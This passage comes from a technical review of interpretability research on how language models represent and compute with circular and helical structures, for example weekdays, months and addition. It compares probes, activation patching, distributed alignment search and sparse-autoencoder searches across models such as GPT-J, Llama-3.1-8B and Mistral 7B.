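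Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested in-between points more broadly in *MAxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods. They fitted splines through the averages for days and years, picked points at random along them and wrote those points into the model as it generated text. Almost all of these points lie between two averages. Steering with the splines was competitive with the best of the other methods, so the points in between don't generally disrupt the model. But the benchmark only checks whether the text mentions the concept, so a point between Monday and Tuesday would score well if the model produced either word.

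Colour differs from all of these because the inputs can vary gradually. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested vision-language models on a sequence of 11 images that changed from yellow through orange to red. The image representations moved along a straight line between the directions for yellow and red. The paper calls this consistent with continuity and notes that training on language could instead have collapsed the colours into separate categories. The intermediate images meet the first of Gupta and colleagues' requirements, because real inputs occupy the points in between. Steering along the line in small steps at an early layer, and looking for plateaus at the named colours, would test the second.

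Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to meeting both requirements with a small network trained to predict the frames of a simulation in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's position into 100 narrow ranges, averaged the activations in each and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Steering the activations along the curve produced frames in which the car moved steadily up the hill, while steering them in a straight line produced a blurred or misplaced car that then jumped to its destination. This network can show an intermediate value as a picture of the car partway up, unlike a language model that has to name a day.

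## Does the model compute with the fitted shape?

A model could do arithmetic with the seven points for the days of the week even if the points between them mean nothing. Papers on fitted shapes make three claims that are easy to confuse. A shape is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is causal if moving an activation along it changes the answer as the shape predicts. It is algorithmic if the model computes the answer by operating on the shape, for example by rotating Monday's point two sevenths of a circle to reach Wednesday's.

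The weekday circle can be read from the activations, and the circular patching of Engels and colleagues shows that the circle in early layers affects the model's answer. A model that converted Thursday to 4 and added 2 could have produced both results. To support the claim that the model computes with the shape, researchers have to find the layers that do the calculation and show that the inputs and the result lie on the shape in those layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, there is fairly good evidence of this for circles of numbers, and evidence against it for circles of months and weekdays.

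### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models add with the Clock algorithm, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, they describe four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
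3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

For 47 + 25, the angles on the period-100 circle are 169.2° and 90°. They add up to 259.2°, which is the angle for 72. On the period-5 circle, 144° and 0° add up to 144°, the angle for a remainder of 2.

The evidence for the first step comes from the patching and ablation experiments with the fitted helix. The main evidence for the third step comes from patching the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted its activation with the nine helix functions of a + b and wrote the fitted vector into a run on a different problem. At some layers, this raised the score of the right answer more than patching in the first 27 principal components of the real activation did, although those components reproduce the activation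 more closely. But the nine functions depend only on the answer, and by the later layers the model needs only the answer. The test shows that the model represents the sum in a form the helix describes well, but it doesn't show how the model computes the sum.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the computation through GPT-J's components. Of its 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mainly carried the helices for a and b, five passed the a + b helix on to the output, and four did both. Eleven MLPs accounted for 95% of the MLPs' combined effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, the a + b helix fit the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passed through later layers. From layer 19, the fit got worse and more of the effect went directly to the answer scores.

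Within the MLPs, about 1% of the neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to answer 80% of the problems when the rest were fixed at their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons as

N(a, b) = Σ_t [c_t·t + Σ_T c_(T,t)·cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T)]

where t is a, b or a + b, and T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. That makes 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, fitted to its inputs across the addition problems. With the fitted inputs in place of the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

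This is a demanding test of the helix as a description but a weaker test of the algorithm, because a neuron's input is just a weighted sum of the activation's entries. If the activation contains helices for a, b and a + b, the inputs will follow the formula regardless of what the neurons compute from them.

### The missing step

Combining two helices takes more than adding vectors. On the period-10 circle, 47 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. Adding their vectors gives a point at 216°, halfway between them, but the last digit of the sum is 2, which belongs at 72°. At least two algorithms can produce the correct angle. The Clock algorithm multiplies cosines and sines, using the angle-addition identities. The Pizza algorithm, the alternative in *The Clock and the Pizza*, starts from the halfway point and in effect doubles its angle to 432°, which is equivalent to 72°.

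Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the identity, but they could not isolate that computation in the model. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the a + b helix had less effect on the answer than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because each of its MLP neurons multiplies two numbers, unlike GPT-J's.

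GPT-J's mistakes offer some independent support for periodic number codes. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Such a code would be expected to produce these errors, because numbers that are 10 apart coincide on the short-period circles. Failures to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but those low answers were no more likely when the last digits added up to 10 or more, so carrying is probably not the cause.

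### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* after studying neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They argued that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each slightly raise the scores of plausible answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another might respond whenever the first number is even.

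About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama to answer correctly. The researchers compared each neuron's responses with a list of rule types, such as "the result lies in this range", and counted a match when the overlap exceeded 60%. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They then silenced all the neurons matching one rule type at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. No single rule is indispensable, because several rules apply to every problem.

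The Clock and heuristic accounts overlap. A neuron that responds when the sum leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 5 follows a heuristic, and it can also be one component of a period-5 circle. The accounts differ on whether the neurons together carry out one calculation or only add separate support for particular answers. Rules based on ranges fit the helix less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that some of the neurons found in Llama look unlike GPT-J's. Nikankin and colleagues admit that the list of rule types, because people wrote it, can impose human categories on the neurons, much as a chosen set of periods can impose waves.

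Testing a model on larger numbers is one way to tell whether it has learned an algorithm or a collection of rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used linear probes to look for the remainders of both inputs and of their sum in the activation at the answer position. Training on addition made the remainders easier to read, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. This shows that clear periodic structure can exist without a general procedure for adding. It doesn't show that the addition step alone failed, because longer numbers are also harder to represent.

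### Where Llama adds six to August

Feucht and colleagues asked which circle, if any, Llama-3.1-8B uses to answer questions like "What month is six months after August?" They compared questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times with plain sums such as "6+8=".

Llama's errors were a first hint that it doesn't compute by rotating round a circle. It got every month question right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when the count went past December. For weekdays, with the week starting on Monday, it got 95% right within the same week and 65% when the count went past Sunday. Rotation has no starting point, so it should handle "two months after December" as easily as "two months after March". However, this evidence depends on the wording of the questions. The Llama 3 8B that Engels and colleagues tested made only one mistake in 144 month problems, 78 of which go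 past December.

To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding the directions in which a model holds one particular quantity. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If the starting month alone moved from October's prompt to April's, the answer should become December. DAS looks for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, for which this works:

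h_new = h + R·(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

Here h is the activation for April's prompt and h′ is the activation for October's. The formula replaces the part of h that lies along the columns of R and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R to make the model output "December" as often as possible, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Feucht and colleagues ran separate searches for the starting value, the offset (the number to add) and the answer. The table gives the success rates on held-out pairs of prompts, at the last token, just before and just after the MLP in layer 18.

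| Task | Starting value, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month drops by about 80 points. This suggests that the model combines the two inputs at layer 18. In plain addition, the two numbers are already partly mixed before the MLP.

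DAS is also supervised, but it doesn't assume a circle or any other shape. Its subspaces have 8 to 16 dimensions, and the months can be arranged in any way within them. The held-out test is fairly easy, because the held-out pairs are mostly new combinations of prompts already seen in training. Llama answers only about 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, and all 4,096 pairs come from those 70.

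The circular probe detects no reliable circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Because the probe can miss a circle that is present, transferring sums from one prompt to another gives better evidence.

### Moving a sum into a calendar question

If layer 18 produces an ordinary number, the result of "6+8=" should also work in a question about months. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the activation for such a sum into a month question, replacing only the part that lies in the answer directions DAS had found for the two tasks. The model then answered "February", as it would if it had computed 14 itself. Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of these transfers gave the predicted answer, and for months the rate was close to the model's ordinary accuracy.

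The reverse transfer is more informative. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. In these transfers, the model never answered with a month, and more than 60% of its answers were either the expected sum or exactly 100 too high. It also kept results for the same month separate, answering 9 for one and 21 for the other, although both mean September. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 are the same point, so layer 18 can't be storing its result only on that circle.

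Llama often fails on "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. But in 63% of transfers from month questions it had answered incorrectly, Llama gave the correct sum on the addition prompt. In those cases, it had added correctly and then failed to convert the number into a month.

The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, are what we would expect from a code made of circles. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't need to represent the hundreds in calendar questions.

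The weekday results were less tidy. Transfers worked only if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days. The two schemes may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the weekday steering used only the periods 2, 5 and 10, in which 10 and 0 are equivalent.

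### The same 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They scored how much of each neuron's output vector lay within the answer directions for plain addition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept those that passed a cut-off of 0.4. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. The model used 16 of them for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. The researchers set aside one extra neuron used for hours. The table shows Llama's accuracy with offsets of up to one full cycle.

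| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons active in the layer 18 MLP | The 28 neurons silenced | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

Silencing the 28 neurons hurts performance far more than silencing the other 99.8% of the MLP. The 28 neurons were chosen using addition alone, so the drop in calendar accuracy when they are silenced is good evidence that addition and the calendar tasks share a mechanism.

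The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Grouping the neurons by the directions of their output vectors, without using sums or waves, gives the same groups. Silencing just the two neurons of period 2 moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

Each neuron in Llama's MLP multiplies two readings of the activation h:

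output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting value and the other on the offset. For example, one neuron's first reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second when the offset is 1 more than a multiple of 5. The six period-5 neurons each push in a fixed direction on the period-5 circle, and their combined push points roughly at the correct remainder.

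This comes closer to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, because the angle-addition identity requires multiplication, but Feucht and colleagues don't show that the products follow the identity. The neurons look like heuristics individually and perform addition on circles together, so the two rival accounts seem to describe the same neurons in this layer at different scales.

Todd and colleagues later trained the same kind of probe on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found sharper base-10 circles at layer 18 than in the original model. They think fine-tuning strengthened a computation the original model already had.

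### Probes fitted on sums and tested on months

The final test uses the sine and cosine probes that Feucht and colleagues trained on plain addition for every whole-number period from 1 to 150. They applied the probes to calendar questions at layer 18, without refitting them. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. To steer the model towards 6, they computed the sine reading s and the cosine reading c for each chosen period T, along with the radius r = √(s² + c²). They then changed the activation so that the readings became

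α·r·sin(2π·6/T) and α·r·cos(2π·6/T)

The model should now answer "June". On average over the prompts, the probability did move to the intended month, weekday, hour or number.

This is a better design than fitting a circle to weekdays and testing it on the same weekday questions. The probes never received a month as a label, so the regression could not have built the calendar into them. The periods did not come from the calendar either, since the steering for months used 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but not 12. The researchers still selected the periods for each task by their overlap with the DAS directions, and they kept 50 and 100 partly because people count in base 10.

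The main weakness of the steering experiment is its scaling factor α of 10, which puts the steered point ten times as far from the centre of each circle as the original, where ordinary activations don't lie. Steering also worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the team's own summary for a wider audience, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason. The transfers between tasks are stronger evidence for a shared sum than the steering because they did not scale up the activations.

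Steering also can't distinguish a ring of last digits from ten unrelated vectors, because pushing the activations in the period-10 plane would favour the correct digit in both cases. The separate groups of neurons are better evidence for separate circles.

### Why patching the month circle still worked

The 2024 and 2026 experiments intervened at different places. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation at the starting day's token, in layers before the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt. According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama copies the offset to the last token at about layer 15 and the starting day at about layer 18, where the addition takes place. If a researcher replaces Monday's activation with Thursday's before the model copies the day, the later layers convert Thursday to a number and add the offset. The answer changes as predicted from the circle, although the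 model doesn't rotate anything around it.

The circle of answers that Engels and colleagues found at Mistral's layer 25 fits the same sequence. In Llama, a circle of answers appears only after the model has computed the sum, so it looks like part of the result. Mistral may work differently. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution against assuming that others share its mechanism.

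Evidence from ordinary text also suggests that the circle is specific to the weekday's own token. On web excerpts, Gupta and colleagues could identify the day almost perfectly from Llama's activation at that token, but at later tokens their accuracy fell to near chance, except in a few scattered layers.

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February. That step amounts to taking the remainder after dividing by 12, and it is where the model could still use the month circle. It is also where the model makes most of its mistakes. Its accuracy on month questions is 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Feucht and colleagues also left out questions that count backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?", and questions that ask how far apart two months are.

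## How do fitted shapes compare with shapes found without labels?

A fit to labelled activations can only find a quantity the researcher already has in mind. Engels and colleagues also searched for circles without labels, using the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had learned. This let them compare a weekday circle from the search with one fitted to labels, in the same model and on the same questions.

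### Grouping the directions of a dictionary

An SAE has to represent a circle with a group of directions. Two directions are enough to span the circle's plane, but then both have to be active at almost every point. The penalty on active directions therefore favours placing many directions around the circle and using only those nearest to each point. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), so Engels and colleagues expected such groups to be easy to find.

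An SAE with two directions in its dictionary, trained on points from a single artificial circle, used both directions on every point. With ten, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active at each point.

The search on real models had three steps:

1. Group the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Run many activations through the SAE, keep only one group's contribution to each, and drop the activations that don't use the group.
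3. Plot the principal components of what remains and look for shapes.

For GPT-2 small, they took a public SAE with about 25,000 directions at layer 7 and sorted the directions into 1,000 groups. They inspected about 500 groups and found rings for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. For Mistral 7B, they trained an SAE with 65,536 directions at layer 8 on more than a billion tokens and clustered the directions into about 2,700 groups. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the days and months again but no other clear case.

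The researchers also scored each GPT-2 group automatically. One score measures whether a two-dimensional pattern splits into two independent quantities, as latitude and longitude might. The other measures whether most points fall in a narrow band, which suggests separate features that rarely occur together. A ring has neither property. Of the 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these groups by eye, so the ranks show that the scores agree with human judgement on known cases. Combining the same two scores differently moved the months to 105th. The researchers were unsure whether some of the other high-scoring groups had interpretations they had missed.

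### Two probes for one circle

To test the Mistral weekday group, Engels and colleagues projected the activations for the 49 weekday questions onto the plane of the group's second and third principal components. They saw a clear ring and fitted a circular probe within the plane. This probe also uses labels, but only to rotate, stretch and skew the points within the plane, which stays fixed. It has four weights, while the ordinary circular probe has ten and can choose any plane within the five leading components of the same activations.

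They fitted both probes at layer 8, then used them to write new days into the model at layers 8 and 6. The scores are average logit differences, and a more negative score means a stronger effect.

| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circular probe | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Probe confined to the SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the SAE-plane probe was somewhat weaker than the ordinary probe, making the new answer about seven times as likely as the old one. At layer 6, the ordinary probe fitted at layer 8 had no effect, but the SAE-plane probe still worked. Ordinary probes refitted at each early layer worked nearly as well as replacing the whole activation, so the model has a usable circle at layer 6, and the layer 8 probe had learned something specific to layer 8.

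The likely cause is the duration in the prompt, which accounts for much of the variation among the 49 activations. A regression can improve its fit by using some components to cancel that variation, as in the decoder that Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe. The cancellation fails if another layer arranges the day and the duration differently. The SAE plane came from a billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, so the pattern of the 49 prompts had little influence on it. This is a good reason to suspect overfitting when a labelled probe scores well on the layer and prompts it was fitted to.

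The SAE plane's robustness doesn't prove that SAEs find truer shapes, although Engels and colleagues raise that possibility. They had an SAE plane for only one model and layer, and their two probes take different numbers of inputs. Restricting an ordinary probe to two components would show how much of the robustness comes from having less freedom.

### What the search assumes

The grouping step finds circles that the SAE has split into fairly small pieces, but it would miss one that the SAE represents with only a few directions. For Mistral, Engels and colleagues linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated directions that stayed connected as a group. A similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, so directions spaced evenly around a flat circle stay together only if there are at least six of them. Seven directions, one for each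 day of the week, would be 51° apart with a similarity of 0.62, not far above the cut-off. Four directions at right angles would fall into four separate groups.

Engels and colleagues varied the cut-off and found that a low value merges all directions into one group, while a high value leaves each direction in its own group. The weekday group appears in a fairly stable range between these extremes. They found that range by checking for the weekday group, which they already knew about, and the same check isn't possible for an unknown shape.

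The choice of what to plot matters too. In most of the rings, the first principal component measured how strongly the group was active, so the whole structure looked more like a cone. The researchers plotted whichever components showed the circle most clearly, usually the second and third. They also coloured each point by its token, so a person still uses labels at the last step, to recognise that the colours run from Monday to Sunday. A ring ordered by an unfamiliar quantity would be much easier to overlook.

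*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups directions that share a low-dimensional subspace, instead of linking similar directions. It sets the number of groups to 512 or 768 and keeps only groups with an estimated rank of at least three. This filter would discard a flat circle centred on the origin, which has rank two, but would keep a cone.

Cosine similarity may also be the wrong basis for grouping. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two directions can vary independently of the similarity of their activity across texts, even in an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly. Two directions can point almost the same way and never be active on the same text.

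### How prompts decide what PCA finds

PCA on weekday prompts also takes no labels, but the researcher chose what varies by writing the prompts. When Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences combining clock hours with weekdays, the hour took up the first principal component and the weekday ring took up the second and third. If every sentence had used the same hour, the ring would probably have moved up to the first two components. If most of the morning sentences had used Monday, PCA would have mixed the hour with the day.

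Removing unwanted variation requires similar knowledge. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Dalili and Mahdavi plotted rings of days and months after centring the activations within each sentence template, which requires knowing which prompts share a template. Even when Gupta and colleagues used web text, they selected excerpts ending in a weekday. In a random sample of text, few tokens would be weekdays, so the ring would have almost no influence on the leading components.

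### One compact group or many pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked when an SAE keeps a curve together. They distinguish three outcomes, which for a circle look like this:

| Outcome | Directions used | Active at any one point | Joint activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About two, spanning the plane | The same ones everywhere | They switch on together |
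| Shattering | Many, each covering a short arc | One or a few | Each tends to exclude the others |
| Dilution | Many, with overlapping arcs | Several, changing gradually | Some pairs go together and others exclude each other |

A dictionary can provably capture a curve if it contains the right directions, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two directions are too similar. For a curve that spans k dimensions, the proof requires the similarity to stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active directions, not a trained SAE's encoder.

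Dalili and Mahdavi explain why training with a penalty on total activation favors extra directions, even when the existing ones already span the plane. Two perpendicular directions can rebuild a point at 45° on a circle of radius 1 with activations of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. A single direction pointing straight at the point needs an activation of only 1, so adding it lowers the penalty.

The number of extra directions depends on the accuracy required. If only one direction can be active at a time, N evenly spaced directions approximate a continuous circle with a worst error of sin(π/N) times the radius. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 directions, and 5% takes 63. Seven weekdays need only seven directions, one for each day, to be represented with no error. An SAE could also give each day its own direction if the days were unrelated, so evidence of a circle has to come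 from the angles between the directions.

In practice, SAEs use more directions than this. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 directions in a Mistral 7B SAE that were active on month names, and the top 12 supplied only 28% of the activity. They also trained a modified SAE whose units are small groups of directions that switch on together. It used eight groups for the months, and the top two supplied 67% of the activity. Inside the main group, the averages for the 12 months formed a complete ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, a classifier using six directions from the modified SAE identified the specific member of a category, such as which weekday, 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE. The modified SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well, and the researchers had to set the maximum group size in advance.

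Bhalla and colleagues tested their three outcomes on artificial data. They embedded 48 known shapes, including circles, helices and spheres, in 128 dimensions and made each data point by adding points from four of them. They then trained SAEs that could use between 3 and 25 directions per data point. When the SAEs could use only a few directions, they split the shapes across unrelated groups of directions. A medium number gave compact groups, and a large number gave dilution. By one measure, capture was best at about four directions, which is surprising because four of these shapes together span between 10 and 11 dimensions on average. The groups were easiest to separate at about 8 to 16 directions, which fits that figure better.

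Researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. They collected activations for known quantities such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year, and measured how much of each curve they could rebuild with more and more SAE directions. The variance explained kept rising until the number of directions well exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, as dilution predicts.

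The SAE directions for years offer an independent check on the helix, because nothing in the SAEs' training specified a period of 10. In most of the SAEs, some directions responded to every tenth year, so they tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Like the peaks in the Fourier spectrum, this is evidence for a period of 10 but not for a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five ways of grouping directions, using the top three directions for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three topics. Measures based on which directions are active together worked best. One of them, an Ising model from physics, estimates whether two directions tend to switch on together or exclude each other after accounting for the rest of the dictionary.

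This contradicts the 2024 search less than it seems to. Cosine grouping links neighbours in a chain, and three directions from around a ring may include no neighbours. Days two steps apart on a regular heptagon, for example, have a cosine similarity of −0.22. The test also has only nine directions in total, and it disadvantages any method that needs the whole ring.

Without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unfamiliar group for the degree of measurement error and uncertainty in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still call their method "a workaround, not a solution", because directions that respond to several things make the pattern of joint activity less clear.

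Their SAEs also learned different individual directions, but the coordinates they gave to points on a known curve matched closely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern across studies. Which directions reappear depends on the dictionary's size, the training objective and the random starting point, while some studies find stable subspaces. Comparing planes therefore makes more sense than comparing single directions when checking an SAE against a labelled fit.

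### Counting the characters in a line

The AI company Anthropic has studied one curve in detail with both approaches. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, but its input is tokens, with no character counts. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the right count at every token.

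The researchers first tried probes and patching, but made little progress. They had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They had also looked for straight lines, and had not expected the model to represent the line width only at newline tokens. They made progress with a dictionary of ten million features, trained without labels with a method related to the SAE, and a graph of which features influenced each other on one prompt. The graph contained separate features for the number of characters so far, the line width and the space remaining.

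Gurnee and colleagues then used the character-count labels to average every feature's activity at each count. They found ten features whose activity rises and falls smoothly over successive ranges. One covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. They also averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance.

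When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and averaged them by count, the result closely followed the curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Replacing the activations in only the six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

Each method missed something that the other caught:

- A linear probe for the count reached an R-squared of 0.985, which would have passed for a straight line. With counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, that score still leaves a typical error of about five characters.
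- Averages by character count mix lines of different widths. The dictionary had three features for roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all widths, one mainly on long lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.
- Examples of text on which the features were active gave little idea of their role. Dozens of them looked vaguely related to newlines until the researchers tested them on text with known counts.
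- The features obscured a simple operation. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the character count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, slightly offset, which signals that the end of the line is near. Described through features, the same step is a large set of separate interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

A Fourier basis would have fit well here but been misleading, because waves of fixed period can't follow ranges that widen as the count grows. Waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

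Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. On the artificial circle, by contrast, the directions had no natural positions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the features. A circle has no starting point, so the way a dictionary divides it may be more arbitrary.

### Using one to check the other

The two approaches have different strengths, and the Manifold Probe falls between them, since it needs labels but not a shape.

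| | Fit to labelled activations | Search without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Can find | A chosen shape for a known quantity, even where it accounts for little of the variance | Quantities nobody thought to label |
| Typical failure | Returns the assumed shape from weak evidence, or fits one layer and one set of prompts | Splits a curve into pieces, or buries it among thousands of groups |
| Data | From dozens of prompts to thousands, with known labels | Hundreds of millions of tokens or more, then a long inspection |
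| Assumes | The quantity, the token and usually the shape | Sparse activity, a dictionary size, a rule for grouping and a person who recognises the result |

A useful check is to measure how much the fitted plane and the SAE plane overlap. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions share about 0.05% of their squared length, so a large overlap is unlikely to be chance. The overlap with SAE groups for other topics is a fairer baseline, because activations use some directions much more than others. The fitted plane should come from an encoding fit, because a probe's weights may point in different directions.

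The SAE plane also allows a cleaner test of calendar order. If researchers choose the plane by a fixed rule before colouring the points by label, they need the labels only for the shortest-route test that Gupta and colleagues used. The result would then not depend on a regression or on picking the best-looking plot.

Each method can usefully be applied to what the other leaves unexplained. According to the survey, a sparse dictionary can leave dense structure in its reconstruction error, so a labelled fit to that error would show whether the SAE had missed part of a circle. A researcher could also subtract the fitted helix from GPT-J's activations and see which SAE features respond to the remainder. This might identify what the helix lacks on multiplication, where nine principal components did better than the helix.

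Labelled results can also be used to measure how much a search without labels misses. Feucht and colleagues found several circles of numbers at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE trained at that layer on ordinary text could be searched for the same circles without using the sums as labels. If the search found only some of them, the list of shapes it finds elsewhere would be incomplete too.
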